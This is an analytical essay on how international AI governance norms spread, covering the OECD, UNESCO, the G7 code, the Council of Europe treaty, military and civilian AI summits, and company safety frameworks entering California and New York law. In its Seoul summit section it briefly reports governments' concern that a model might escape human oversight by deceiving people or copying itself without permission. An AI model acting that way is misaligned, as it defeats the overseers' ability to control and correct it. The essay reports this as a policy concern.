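Small groups of states have so far written AI norms with no penalties for outsiders and hardly any for members. The G7, for example, has never tried to close its markets to untested models. Some of these norms have spread to most of the world on paper, and one definition is now part of binding law.

### From an expert group to the G20

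In May 2018 an OECD committee decided to bring together experts to draft principles for trustworthy AI. The group of more than 50 people from governments, companies, trade unions, universities and campaign groups had met four times by February 2019, according to the background note to the OECD's *Recommendation of the Council on Artificial Intelligence* (2019). Ministers adopted the text in May 2019. AIhub's *Forty-two countries adopt new OECD Principles on Artificial Intelligence* (2019) lists the first adherents as the OECD's 36 members at the time plus Argentina, Brazil, Colombia, Costa Rica, Peru and Romania.

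Five weeks later, G20 leaders meeting in Osaka welcomed AI principles drawn from the OECD's. Japan, an OECD member, chaired the G20 that year, which must have helped. China, Russia, India, Indonesia, South Africa and Saudi Arabia had now approved the wording, though none of them had signed the original.

Formal adherence to the OECD's AI principles has grown slowly since then. Of those six G20 countries, only Saudi Arabia is known to have joined since the end of 2023, when the OECD counted 46 adherents. The OECD now gives a total of 47, although Saudi Gazette's *Saudi Arabia joins OECD Recommendation on AI* (2025) implies 48. The total has grown by five or six in seven years and equals about a quarter of the number of states in the world.

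The states that joined later did not weaken the OECD's AI principles. The original safety principle was that AI systems should work properly and not pose "unreasonable" risks, even when people misuse them. In May 2024 the OECD added that people should be able to override, repair or shut down a system that threatens undue harm or behaves in undesired ways. The report that proposed the change (OECD, 2024) linked it to discussions at Britain's summit the previous November about humans losing control of AI. The idea had therefore moved from the summit into the OECD's text within six months. But the new clause calls for these mechanisms only "as appropriate", and doesn't specify who must install them or who decides when to use them.

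### A definition that legislators borrowed

The OECD's definition of an AI system has spread further into law than any other part of its text. It roughly covers machine-based systems that infer from their input how to produce outputs, such as predictions, content or decisions, that can affect their surroundings. The EU put the definition into its AI Act, and the Council of Europe put it into its convention. The OECD says the United States and the United Nations also use it.

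A definition imposes no duties by itself, but it determines which software a law covers. The European Commission's first draft of the AI Act, in 2021, defined AI using a list of programming techniques, and legislators later replaced that definition with one close to the OECD's. That is better evidence of influence than a signature, because the EU gave up its own wording. The influence probably ran both ways, though, since most EU governments belong to the OECD, which revised its definition in November 2023, when the negotiations on the AI Act were almost over.

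The influence of the principles themselves is harder to establish. The OECD's 2024 report found that 41 of the 46 adherents had a national AI strategy, while only a few countries had one in 2017. Italy, Korea, Lithuania and Turkey reported drawing on the principles when they wrote theirs. But many governments would have written an AI strategy anyway, and almost any strategy that includes commitments to research funding and inclusive growth will match several OECD principles.

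The OECD was also assessing its own work, so the complaints it recorded are more credible than the praise. Adherents struggled most with turning such general principles into practical measures. One wanted more work on whether the principles were effective against the risks of frontier systems.

### What UNESCO kept and what it added

UNESCO's members adopted their own text in November 2021. Unlike the principles written by small groups of states, it came from a forum with worldwide membership, although many members had little to do with the drafting. UNESCO's *Final Report by the Rapporteur of the Intergovernmental Meeting of Experts* (2021) records that 102 of the 193 member states took part in the negotiations that spring. The United States, which had left UNESCO, attended as an observer.

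UNESCO's *Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2022) overlaps heavily with the OECD's principles. Both cover a system's whole life cycle, address "AI actors", and call for transparency, explainability and accountability. UNESCO declined to adopt a single definition of AI, arguing that any definition would need to change over time, and the OECD changed its own definition two years later.

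The OECD and UNESCO safety clauses differ more in tone than in effect. The OECD clause rules out unreasonable risks, while UNESCO's members agreed that unwanted harms should be "addressed, prevented and eliminated". Taken literally, UNESCO's wording is far stricter, and no developer could meet it. Neither clause specifies who must run which test, so neither is a norm by Jurkovich's standard.

UNESCO's additions matter more. Its members agreed that nobody should use AI for social scoring or mass surveillance, and that humans should make the final decision when it may be irreversible or a matter of life and death. They gave the most technologically advanced countries a "responsibility of solidarity" towards the least advanced. They also wrote chapters on gender, culture and the environment, topics that the OECD text covers in a phrase or not at all.

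On surveillance, then, the universal forum produced the stricter wording. But the Recommendation is voluntary, and because nobody was going to enforce the clause, even countries that use AI for mass surveillance could accept it. Global Issues' *UNESCO Member States Adopt Recommended Ethics for AI* (2021) points out that the adopters include countries known for such surveillance, often of minorities and dissidents.

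There is some evidence that countries are using UNESCO's AI principles. UNESCO offers a "readiness assessment", a structured review of how prepared a country is to develop and use AI ethically. Indice Latam reports that about 50 countries are working with it, 14 of them in Latin America, and that Chile was the first to finish. India released its assessment at the New Delhi summit, according to CADE's *UNESCO and India release AI readiness assessment* (2026). UNESCO also says it helped 60 members bring the principles into their laws and policies in 2024. Several of these countries are outside the OECD, so UNESCO has reached governments that the OECD did not. However, completing the assessment does not require a government to cut back on surveillance cameras.

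The United States rejoined UNESCO in 2023 and will leave again on 31 December 2026, according to Axios' *U.S. again withdraws from UNESCO, citing anti-Israel bias and "woke" causes* (2025). The legal effect is slight because the Recommendation never bound the United States. But from January 2027, the "all members" described as having adopted the text will no longer include the country with the most frontier AI developers.

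### The G7 code and its friends

Under Japan's presidency in 2023, the G7 agreed on guiding principles and a code of conduct for organisations that develop advanced AI. Under the code, developers should test their models before and after release, use outside testers as well as their own, publish the models' capabilities and limits, and share information about incidents. The code is voluntary, but it specifies who should do what, so it is closer to a norm in the strict sense than anything in the OECD or UNESCO principles.

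In 2024, under Italy's presidency, the G7 asked the OECD to find a way to monitor whether companies followed the code, according to the OECD's *Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework*. The resulting public questionnaire was launched in February 2025, and the first round produced 25 reports. AI CERTs, citing a count by the Brookings Institution, lists Microsoft, OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Fujitsu among the participants. Three of these are among the five labs that Epoch AI places at the frontier of computing power. A second version of the questionnaire is open to more kinds of organisation, including those that deploy other companies' models.

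In these reports, companies describe their own practices. AI CERTs writes that the reports go online after a check for completeness, which is much less thorough than an audit. Observatorio Global UDLAP's review of the first round called for a clearer purpose, comparable answers, stronger incentives to take part, and more evidence of what companies had done rather than what they intended to do. If a lab already tested its models, filling in the form may have changed only how much outsiders could read about it, which has some value to anyone trying to hold the lab to its commitments.

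Meanwhile Japan has recruited governments to a Friends Group, which has grown quickly:

- May 2024: 49 countries and regions, mostly OECD members, according to *Enhancements and next steps for the G7 Hiroshima AI Process*.
- October 2025: 57 countries and one region, according to Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications' *Latest Update on the Hiroshima AI Process Friends Group and Partners’ Community* (2025).
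- March 2026: 66 countries and regions, along with 38 partner organisations, according to the same ministry's *Outcome of the Second In-Person Meeting* (2026).

Sixty-six is about a third of the world's states, the share at which Finnemore and Sikkink expect a norm to reach its tipping point. This norm is unlikely to do so, because the group's members have not adopted anything comparable to women's suffrage or a landmine ban. The code is addressed to developers, and the group's action plan for 2026 consists of voluntary activities such as workshops. The World Economic Forum (2025) sees the process as a flexible way for countries still building their AI institutions to align with shared principles before they regulate. That may prove right, but governments can attend workshops without requiring developers to do anything.

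### A treaty that no state has ratified

The Council of Europe's 46 members negotiated a binding convention on AI with the EU and eleven other states, including the United States, Canada, Japan and Mexico, and adopted it in May 2024. Parties must make sure that their use of AI respects human rights, democracy and the rule of law, and must assess and reduce the risks. The convention does not cover national defence or most research and development.

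The hardest subject in the talks was how the treaty should apply to companies. Press accounts described the United States as the main advocate of limiting it to public authorities, while campaigners wanted the same duties for governments and businesses. Under the compromise, each party must apply the convention to its own authorities and to companies acting for them. For all other companies, it must declare whether it will apply the same obligations or take "other appropriate measures" to address the risks.

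The declarations in the Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* show different ways of applying the treaty to companies. Norway will apply the full obligations, Ukraine has chosen other measures, and the EU will apply the obligations through its AI Act. A government that hosts frontier developers could presumably cite existing consumer law, or even voluntary commitments, as appropriate measures.

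Letting each party choose is roughly the approach that follows from Gilligan's model. By October 2026, 20 states and the EU had signed the convention, including the United States, Britain, Canada, Japan, Israel and Uruguay. Counting the EU's 27 members, the signatures cover all but four of the Council's member states.

The EU ratified the treaty on 15 May 2026 (Council of Europe, 2026), but nobody else has. The treaty needs five ratifications, three of them from Council of Europe members, before it takes effect, according to the encyclopaedia entry *Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*. At least four more parties must therefore ratify, and because the EU isn't a Council member, at least three of those must be. By October 2026 the treaty had been open for signature for 25 months and was still not in force, whereas the landmine treaty took 15 months.

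When the EU signed the convention in 2024, Commission president Ursula von der Leyen wrote that "the European Artificial Intelligence Act goes global", Eunews reported. That overstates what the convention does, because it leaves out most of what makes the Act demanding. The EU is also the only party to have ratified it, and did so by promising to apply a law it already had. By the test Downs and colleagues propose, the EU's ratification has so far added almost no depth.

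### Military AI loses signatures

Military AI is the only field where support for a new text has clearly fallen. The Netherlands and South Korea began a series of summits in The Hague in February 2023 on the responsible military use of AI, and each summit has produced a non-binding document for states to endorse.

| Summit | Endorsements | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Hague, 2023 | More than 50 | Yes | Yes |
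| Seoul, 2024 | More than 60 | Yes | No |
| A Coruña, 2026 | 45 by July 2026 | No | No |

The United States also launched its own declaration at The Hague. Nearly 60 states had endorsed it by the end of 2024, but China and Russia had not. Endorsing governments agree, for example, to review new military AI for legality, to test it, and to be able to switch it off if it behaves in unintended ways. The first version included a commitment to keep humans in control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. The United States removed that sentence before it invited other governments to endorse the declaration in November 2023.

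The nuclear commitment reappeared in the Seoul document, which China did not endorse. Two months later, Xi affirmed much the same principle with Biden. China was willing to agree to it with another great power but not in a forum that others had organised, as with missile launch notices.

The Netherlands and South Korea then took the issue of military AI to the UN General Assembly. In December 2024 about 160 states voted for a resolution on it, and only Russia and North Korea voted against. The resolution affirmed that international law applies and invited states to submit their views, but it contained considerably less than the Seoul document. A second resolution a year later arranged informal talks in Geneva.

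Only 35 of the 85 governments at the third summit, in Spain in February 2026, signed its declaration on the day, according to Dawn's *US, China opt out of joint declaration on AI use in military*. The declaration's 20 principles were modest, covering human responsibility for weapons, clear chains of command, risk assessment, testing, and sharing information about national oversight "where consistent with national security". RSIS (2026) counted 40 endorsements later that month, and the list kept by Spain's Ministry of Foreign Affairs had reached 45 by July. The list includes France, Britain and Pakistan, but none of the other six nuclear-armed states.

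*US, China opt out of joint declaration on AI use in military* (Waldersee, 2026) reported that tension between Washington and its European allies had made some governments hesitant to sign. Geopolitechs' *U.S. and China Decline to Join Military AI Responsibility Declaration* noted that China's delegate spoke at the summit in favour of openness and inclusiveness, but China, like the United States, did not sign. Each summit issues a new document, so a state that did not sign the third has not withdrawn from the second, but RSIS doubts that there will be a fourth.

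### The five texts compared

| | Breadth | Depth | Compliance | Durability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OECD Principles | 47 or 48 adherents, and a G20 version | Low | Too general to measure | Good: two revisions in seven years |
| UNESCO Recommendation | All members at adoption | Low, except on surveillance | Doubtful on surveillance | The United States is leaving |
| G7 code | 25 company reports, 66 friendly governments and regions | Some for developers that did not already test | Known only from companies' own reports | Fair: successive G7 chairs have kept it going |
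| Council of Europe convention | 21 signatures, one ratification | Some for governments, optional for most companies | Not yet in force | Untested |
| Military AI summits | From more than 60 endorsements to 45 | Low | No system for checking | Weak |

The G7 code probably covers frontier AI best, because several of the most important AI companies have reported on how they apply it. The OECD's text has lasted longest. None of the five has both wide acceptance and a demanding rule that anyone can verify is being followed.

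### Persuasive, or merely undemanding?

General principles may spread because they require nothing of the states that endorse them. The Friends Group gained 17 members in under two years, while the OECD Principles, whose adherents are expected to do their best to carry them out, gained one or two. Twenty states have signed the Council of Europe's convention, but none has ratified it, so it binds none of them. At the General Assembly, a resolution on military AI won about 160 votes once it was mostly a request for opinions.

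These comparisons are only suggestive. Japan campaigned hard for its Friends Group, and even an enthusiastic government takes longer to ratify a treaty than to join a group like this. The UNESCO text also complicates the argument, because obeying its clause on mass surveillance would require major changes from some members. They could adopt it easily because it isn't enforced, so a lack of enforcement can help a text spread in much the same way as vague wording.

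Some governments chose not to sign the principles from the third military summit, even though these were about as undemanding as those from the second, so the ease of signing can't explain the result. Their hesitation makes more sense if governments sign partly to show which other states they want to be associated with. Finnemore and Sikkink explained norm cascades this way, and their explanation implies that support can decline when the leading state loses interest.

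The case for persuasion is strongest where governments had a practical problem to solve. EU legislators needed a definition of AI that new programming techniques would not make obsolete, and the OECD had one that its members had already debated. Chile and India needed to find out what their institutions lacked, and UNESCO supplied a method. Harrison's finding that American documents moved towards the EU's language of "trustworthy AI" is also easier to explain if officials were looking for ideas they could use.

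The principles probably attracted so many signatories because the wording required little of them, and some governments later acted on the principles because they found them useful. Neither the signatures nor the later actions have yet produced much evidence about safety. The OECD text has included a clause on overriding a dangerous system since May 2024, but a regulator who wanted to apply it would still have to decide which systems it covered, who had to build the override mechanism, and how to test it.

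## What happened to safety commitments as the AI summits grew?

Support for the military AI summits shrank while their principles stayed much the same. At the civilian AI summits, by contrast, the number of states endorsing the declaration rose from 28 at Bletchley Park in November 2023 to 87 at New Delhi in February 2026, and the word "safety" disappeared from the text. The lists of signatories and the leaked drafts suggest that this change mainly reflected the priorities of the host governments and, by 2026, those of the United States. They fit that explanation better than dilution, although the overall pattern resembles dilution.

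### Four declarations side by side

Britain invited 27 other countries, including China, and the EU to Bletchley Park. In *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (UK government, 2023), the participants agreed that the most capable models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm", whether or not anyone intended it. They also agreed that developers of these models had a particularly strong responsibility to make them safe, including by testing them. They did not specify any tests or say what result should stop a release, but they promised to meet again in 2024 and to bring in more countries.

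Six months later in Seoul, governments produced two main texts, both in the Australian government's *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024). The leaders of ten countries and the EU signed a short declaration. The next day, ministers from 27 countries and the EU signed a longer statement, the most demanding text of the summit series. They described two severe risks. A model might escape human oversight, for example by deceiving people or copying itself without permission, or it might help terrorists or other private groups acquire chemical or biological weapons. The ministers cited Security Council Resolution 1540, the order against trafficking in such weapons.

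The ministers also planned to identify thresholds, the points at which a model's risks would become severe without safeguards. One threshold might be the ability to guide a novice through making a nerve agent. The ministers wanted proposals ready before the next summit, in Paris. The wording was cautious ("we plan to collaborate", "with the ambition of"), but governments now had a specific task and a deadline, which the Bletchley text had not given them.

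In the Élysée's *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet* (2025), the Paris signatories praised the two earlier summits and wrote, "we note the voluntary commitments launched there", but they did not mention thresholds. The only specific danger they promised to keep addressing was AI's effect on the integrity of information.

A year later in New Delhi, governments recognised the importance of security in AI systems and of "industry-led voluntary measures". The full text of the *AI Impact Summit Declaration, New Delhi* (Embassy of India, Belgrade, 2026) uses the word "voluntary" ten times and never uses the word "risk".

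| | Bletchley, 2023 | Seoul ministers, 2024 | Paris, 2025 | New Delhi, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| States | 28 | 27 | 57 | 87 |
| Catastrophic risk | "serious, even catastrophic, harm" | "severe risks" from weapons and loss of oversight | None | None |
| Testing | "systems for safety testing" | "credible external evaluations" | None | "benchmarks", in a shared collection of tools |
| Thresholds | None | Proposals due before Paris | None | None |
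| Follow-up | "meeting again in 2024" | Thresholds and a scientific report before Paris | Earlier commitments "noted" | "continued cooperation", with no date |

Published totals for the last two summits vary. The Élysée's list numbers 58 countries but includes Estonia twice. The Indian embassy lists 87 countries, plus the EU and a UN agricultural fund. Dawn counted 86 countries when India released the text, and Vikaspedia, an Indian information portal, gives a total of 91 countries and organisations.

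The early texts were not very strict. The Bletchley declaration had little depth by the test that Downs and colleagues use, because it required little of states that they would not have done anyway. The main loss between 2024 and 2026 was the plan for thresholds, which might have established when a developer should stop.

### What developing countries got

Development was on the agenda from the start. At Bletchley, governments welcomed efforts to help developing countries build their own expertise, though this took up part of one paragraph of their declaration. In Seoul, ministers made "inclusivity" one of the three headings in their statement and agreed that testing methods should account for different languages and cultures.

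In Paris it became the main subject. The signatories called for closing digital divides and avoiding market concentration, and acknowledged the African Union's AI strategy. They discussed AI's energy use, which no earlier summit in the series had done, and planned a network of observatories to study AI's effects on jobs. Nine countries, including India, Kenya, Nigeria, Morocco and Chile, founded a platform to fund and support public-interest AI projects.

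The New Delhi text is almost entirely about access and use. It covers affordable computing, shared research facilities, retraining workers, and copying successful applications from one country to another. In *What got lost in the global AI summit circuit?*, Alanoca and Okolo (2026) credit India with a less Western agenda built around "middle powers" and countries' control over their own technology. The New Delhi summit was the first in the series that people could attend without an invitation, and the organisers recorded 600,000 participants, compared with about 100 at Bletchley.

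But governments added developing countries' concerns to the agenda while making few commitments to address them. Governments in New Delhi mostly "take note" of voluntary charters, platforms and playbooks. Nobody promised to pay for a data centre in Malawi or to give its universities cheaper access to a model. A week before the Paris summit, Hersey (2025) reported in *Expectations for Paris AI summit agreement further reduced, draft documents show* that the drafts were becoming less ambitious on human rights, job protection, the environment and global governance. Commitments weakened on nearly everything, so governments did not simply trade safety for development.

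### Did growth cause the loss?

The list of Paris signatories makes it unlikely that newcomers weakened the declaration's safety language. Of the 35 states that signed in Paris but not at Bletchley, 21 were members of the EU. The EU had already signed the Bletchley text, and its AI Act placed stricter duties on frontier developers than any summit declaration had. Denmark or Slovenia had little apparent reason to insist on removing a reference to catastrophic harm. The other 14 states included Norway, New Zealand, Monaco and the Vatican.

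Developing countries had also accepted the stronger language. India, Indonesia, Kenya, Nigeria, the Philippines and Rwanda signed the ministers' statement in Seoul, which included a plan for risk thresholds.

The text weakened even though some of the original signatories did not sign it. Six of the 28 Bletchley countries are missing from the Élysée's list: the United States, Britain, Israel, the Philippines, Saudi Arabia and Turkey. The Paris text had twice as many signatories as Bletchley's, but it lost the United States, which has most of the frontier developers.

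The summits also differ from the clubs in the theory of dilution, where newcomers can block or vote down proposals and existing members have to accept this. At a summit, the host circulates a text and each government decides whether to sign it. France published its statement even though the United States and Britain did not sign, so neither had a veto.

China's record is the best evidence for the dilution argument. *From Turing to Tomorrow* (2025), a history of British AI policy, points out that China did not sign in Seoul, where governments agreed on the most, but did sign in Paris, where they agreed on much less. MLex, a regulatory news service, reported that a Chinese envoy in Paris disparaged the international scientific report on AI safety that governments had commissioned at Bletchley. Yet China had accepted the word "catastrophic" in 2023. Beijing would presumably have refused to sign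 the Seoul leaders' promise to "protect and promote democratic values", but China also did not sign the ministers' statement, which has no such phrase.

### Who wanted the changes?

None of the known drafts shows which government was behind a particular edit, so the answer has to come from dates and governments' public actions.

An early draft of the Paris statement that MLex saw committed governments to "clear monitoring" of progress on the commitments made at the first two summits, including leading developers' promise in Seoul to publish safety frameworks. The final version merely noted those commitments and no longer mentioned the network of AI safety institutes. Transformer's *Leaked* describes a draft dated 30 January 2025 that barely mentioned risks. After the summit, Transformer's *The embarrassing failure of the Paris AI Summit* reported that the final text was identical to that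 draft, which Stuart Russell, a prominent AI researcher, had called "negligence of an unprecedented magnitude".

The draft was dated 30 January, only ten days after President Trump took office. That gave his administration little time to rewrite the text, and the United States then refused to sign it. The drafters might have begun to soften it after the American election in November, hoping to keep the United States involved. If so, they misjudged the new administration's objections. Vice President Vance warned against excessive regulation in his Paris speech, and the statement still contained plenty about inclusion, sustainability and the UN.

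Britain, which had started the summit series, refused for a different reason. CSIS's *France's AI Action Summit* quotes a British spokesperson who said the statement lacked "practical clarity on global governance". Britain also wanted more in it about national security.

The change of host fits the timing better than the change of US president. Britain held the first summit and co-chaired the second. France and India co-chaired the third, and India held the fourth. *The Future of the AI Summit Series* (2026) observes that each summit's focus has largely followed the host's national priorities. France's priorities were clear well before Trump's election. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) describes five French workstreams, only one of which covered safety. It adds that Anne Bouverot, who ran the summit, wanted to launch a €500 million fund for public-interest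 AI, a scheme to pay for computing in poorer countries, and a world AI organisation. These ideas came from a French commission that reported in March 2024, two months before the Seoul summit.

The proposed world organisation would have set binding standards and rules for auditing AI systems, more than anyone had agreed to in Seoul, so France did not oppose all strict rules. But RUSI's *We Need to Avert an AI Safety Winter* describes a summit whose banners read "AI Science, not Science Fiction" and whose programme gave companies no chance to report on the safety frameworks they had promised.

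Hosts also wanted investment. France announced commitments worth more than €109 billion, according to CSIS, and Fortune (2026) reported an investment boost of about $200 billion for India. Alanoca and Okolo argue that companies dominated the New Delhi summit while its organisers kept campaign groups out of the main discussions. But commercial pressure is hard to separate from the host's priorities, because attracting investment was one of them. Britain also wanted AI companies to invest, and its summit's declaration still warned that AI could cause "catastrophic" harm.

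American preferences explain more of what happened in New Delhi. Brookings reports that Michael Kratsios, the White House's science and technology adviser, told the summit that the United States would "totally reject global governance of AI". The United States then endorsed the summit's declaration. It could do both because the declaration did not establish any global governance. India had good reason to want the American signature because it joined Pax Silica, the American-led group on chip supply, during the same summit. But India may have preferred voluntary measures anyway. The Council of the EU's *AI Impact Summit Declaration* (2026), a draft dated 10 February, is almost word for word the text that governments endorsed nine days later, so any bargaining over its substance had finished before the leaders arrived.

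Safety commitments probably did weaken in New Delhi, but the number of signatories was not the main reason. The United States, China, Russia and Iran were unlikely to all endorse a text that contained much about dangerous models, and it would have contained just as little if only those four and India had signed. In Paris, the host's choices seem to have mattered most. Four summits are too few to establish the cause, especially since the host, the American president and the number of signatories all changed in the nine months between Seoul and Paris.

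### The scientific report

The work that began at Bletchley and Seoul could continue whether or not anyone mentioned it in Paris. At Bletchley, governments commissioned a scientific assessment of advanced AI, chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. Bengio's team released an interim version in time for Seoul and the first full *International AI Safety Report* in January 2025. The report covers what general-purpose models can do, what harm they might cause, and how well known safeguards work. It makes no policy recommendations, which must help governments that disagree about policy keep supporting it.

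The full report appeared less than two weeks before the Paris summit, yet Knott's *Paris AI Summit summary* notes that the signatories did not refer to it. Bengio and more than a hundred other experts nevertheless published a second edition in February 2026, shortly before the New Delhi summit. The report doesn't commit any government to act on its findings, but it has done part of what the Bletchley signatories promised by building a shared understanding of the risks and keeping it up to date.

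### The network that dropped "safety" from its name

In Seoul, the ten leaders and the EU also said they aimed to link their AI safety institutes, the public bodies that test advanced models and study how to test them. The network started in November 2024 with ten members: Australia, Britain, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea and the United States. Kenya is the only member that did not sign the leaders' declaration in Seoul. The membership has not changed since the network started, so China and India have never belonged.

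In December 2025, members of the International Network of AI Safety Institutes met in San Diego and renamed it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. Britain became its coordinator, according to the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*. Britain and the United States had removed "safety" from the names of their own institutes earlier that year. The new network name may have made it easier for the Trump administration to stay. NIST (2026), the standards agency that houses the American institute, writes that the institute hosted the San Diego meeting and will "continue to advocate for U.S. interests" in the network.

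The work has become more concrete since the change of name. Members had earlier run several joint tests of AI models, including one on agents (systems that carry out tasks on their own). UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) reports that members met in Seoul in July 2026 and completed their first guidance on good practice. The guidance, which is for independent testers, covers how to decide what a test is for, choose suitable benchmarks, and keep settings and scoring consistent so that others can compare the results.

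It also covers elicitation, which means getting a model to show the most it can do. Poor elicitation can make a dangerous model look harmless. If one institute gives a model a single attempt at a hacking task and another gives it a hundred attempts and better tools, they may reach opposite conclusions. The Canadian, French and Singaporean institutes published separate papers on related problems, such as which test details to keep secret to prevent misuse. Members plan to focus on agents next.

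Ministers in Seoul said in 2024 that their institutes would collaborate on safety testing guidelines, and two years later the institutes did. This is probably the clearest case of governments keeping a summit promise. The guidance builds on an American document, which also suggests that the United States will still help write technical norms while refusing political ones. But the network can't make a developer hand over a model. It also doesn't address which results should prevent a release, a question that thresholds were meant to settle.

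The network's ten members had the staff to run tests and kept working through a change of government in Washington, while the much larger summits changed subject with each host. The network may have lasted partly because it drew little attention, so a president who wanted to reject global governance publicly would gain little by withdrawing engineers from a workshop on scoring methods.

### Geneva, 2027

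Switzerland will hold the next summit in Geneva on 21 and 22 June 2027, according to BAKOM's *Geneva AI Summit 2027* (2026). The United Arab Emirates is due to hold the following one in 2028, according to Digital Watch's *Geneva to host 2027 global AI summit* (2026). The gap between summits is growing, from six months between the first two to sixteen between New Delhi and Geneva, which is long enough for developers to release several generations of models.

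The theme of the 2027 Geneva summit is "Bridging Innovation and Trust". The Swiss government's two priorities are to use AI for prosperity and progress for all and to foster "trustworthy, responsible and safe use". Fabiola Gianotti, who ran the physics laboratory CERN from 2016 to 2025, will help set the summit's direction. Governments, companies, researchers and campaigners can take part in preparatory events. The Swiss Federal Council puts the cost of the main event at about 6 million Swiss francs and promises that sponsors' money will not influence the agenda or the political outcome (*Federal Council sets out strategic direction for the Geneva AI Summit 2027*, 2026).

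"Safe" is therefore back in the host's plans, but so far without any mention of testing or thresholds. The Geneva summit will help test why those two disappeared. If some 90 governments sign a text that restores them, the size of the group can't have kept them out. If the governments don't, the result will be harder to interpret, because US opposition to global governance would explain it as well as the number of signatories would.

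## How did written safety frameworks pass from a few companies into law?

At the Seoul summit, AI companies each promised to publish a safety framework, a document that sets out which dangerous capabilities a developer tests for and what it will do if it finds them. Much of that promise is now law in California. Unlike the OECD principles or the G7 code, this norm began with developers. Governments planned at the same summit to produce risk thresholds, but never did.

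### The first company policies

Anthropic published the first framework, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023, according to METR's *Published company policies*. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, had helped develop the approach. OpenAI followed that December and Google DeepMind in May 2024.

In such a framework, the developer first names a dangerous capability, such as giving someone with an ordinary science degree real help in making a biological weapon. It then describes how it will test for that capability and which safeguards it must have ready if a model has it. These might include better protection against theft and filters that block dangerous requests. In early versions of its framework, Anthropic promised to pause if it could not provide the safeguards in time.

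The promise to pause went beyond what companies had promised the White House. In July 2023, seven companies agreed to test their models before release and report the models' abilities and limits, and nine more later made the same commitments. These commitments did not specify which test results should stop a release.

### Twenty signatories, twelve frameworks

Sixteen companies from six countries, including China's Zhipu AI, signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments in Seoul in May 2024. AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) reproduces the text. Each company agreed to set thresholds beyond which a risk was "intolerable", explain how it had chosen them, and publish its framework before the Paris summit in February 2025. The companies promised "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if they could not keep the risk below the threshold. But each company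 chose its own thresholds and could change its approach if it publicly explained why.

Four more companies (01.AI, Magic, Minimax and Nvidia) signed later. Twelve of the 20 signatories had published a framework by late 2025, according to METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*. Of the other eight, six had published nothing, IBM had only summarised its existing practices, and Samsung's framework covered AI that runs on its devices. Nine of the eleven American signatories had published a framework, compared with three of the nine from other countries. None of the three Chinese signatories had published one. American developers had more advanced models to explain, and probably faced more pressure from critics at home to do so.

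Three of the twelve developers already had frameworks before the Seoul summit, so the summit can account for nine at most. Growth has since stalled, and *Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026) still counted twelve developers nearly a year later.

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) points out that Alibaba and DeepSeek neither signed in Seoul nor published a framework. In December 2024, both were among 17 Chinese companies that signed safety commitments drawn up by China's AI Industry Alliance. They promised to test their models, set up teams to manage risks, protect data, and be more open about what their models can do. These promises overlap with the good practices in the Seoul text and spread the testing norm to companies that text had not reached. But they leave out its most demanding part, which is to publish thresholds and stop if a model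 crosses one. Acharya would probably call this localisation.

### What legislators kept and what they left out

The EU's AI Act of 2024 places extra duties on developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk". The Act presumes that any model that took more than 10²⁵ calculations to train carries this risk. Independent experts wrote a code of practice that explains how to meet these duties, and the European Commission published it in July 2025. Signing is voluntary, but a developer that doesn't sign must show another way that it complies with the Act.

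California's legislature first passed a stricter bill, SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024 (Goodwin, 2025). Its successor, SB 53, became law in September 2025. It applies most fully to developers that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ calculations and whose corporate group earns more than $500 million a year. These developers must write, publish, implement and comply with a safety framework. They must also send the state regular summaries of the catastrophic risks from models they use internally, so the law covers some dangers that arise before release.

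AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) contains unusually direct evidence of how norms spread. Legislators wrote that the major developers had already made safety frameworks "an industry best practice", but that not all of them reported consistently or in enough detail. They also defined an AI model in words very close to the OECD's.

New York's legislature had passed its own bill, the RAISE Act, in June 2025. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December on condition that legislators revise it. She objected that the bill imposed broad duties "without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The law firm A&O Shearman reports that Hochul and legislative leaders used California's law as their framework, and MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations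 (RAISE Act)* adds that they kept several of New York's provisions.

| | Seoul, 2024 | EU code, 2025 | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legal force | Voluntary | Voluntary way to meet binding duties | Binding since January 2026 | Binding from January 2027 |
| Framework | Publish it | Give it to the EU's AI Office, and publish a summary where necessary | Publish and follow it | Publish and follow it |
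| If the risk stays too high | Do not develop or deploy | Do not proceed | Whatever the company's framework says | Whatever the company's framework says |
| Serious incidents | No duty to report | Report within 2 to 15 days | Report within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | Report within 72 hours |
| Maximum fine | None | 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation | $1 million, or $3 million for repeat violations |

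The two American laws do not forbid developers to release a model that poses an unreasonable risk of critical harm, although SB 1047 and the New York bill of June 2025 would have. The EU code has an equivalent prohibition, but the developer is the first to judge whether a risk is acceptable.

The American laws require companies to keep the promises in their frameworks, so a company that writes "we may consider pausing" is committed to much less than one that writes "we will not release such a model." Stelling and colleagues found hedged wording like "may consider" in most frameworks. A cautious lawyer might therefore advise a company to promise less.

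### Do companies keep their promises?

Four leading developers agreed at Bletchley to give governments access to their models before release. Five months later, three of them had not given Britain's AI Safety Institute that access, according to a Politico report cited in Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit*.

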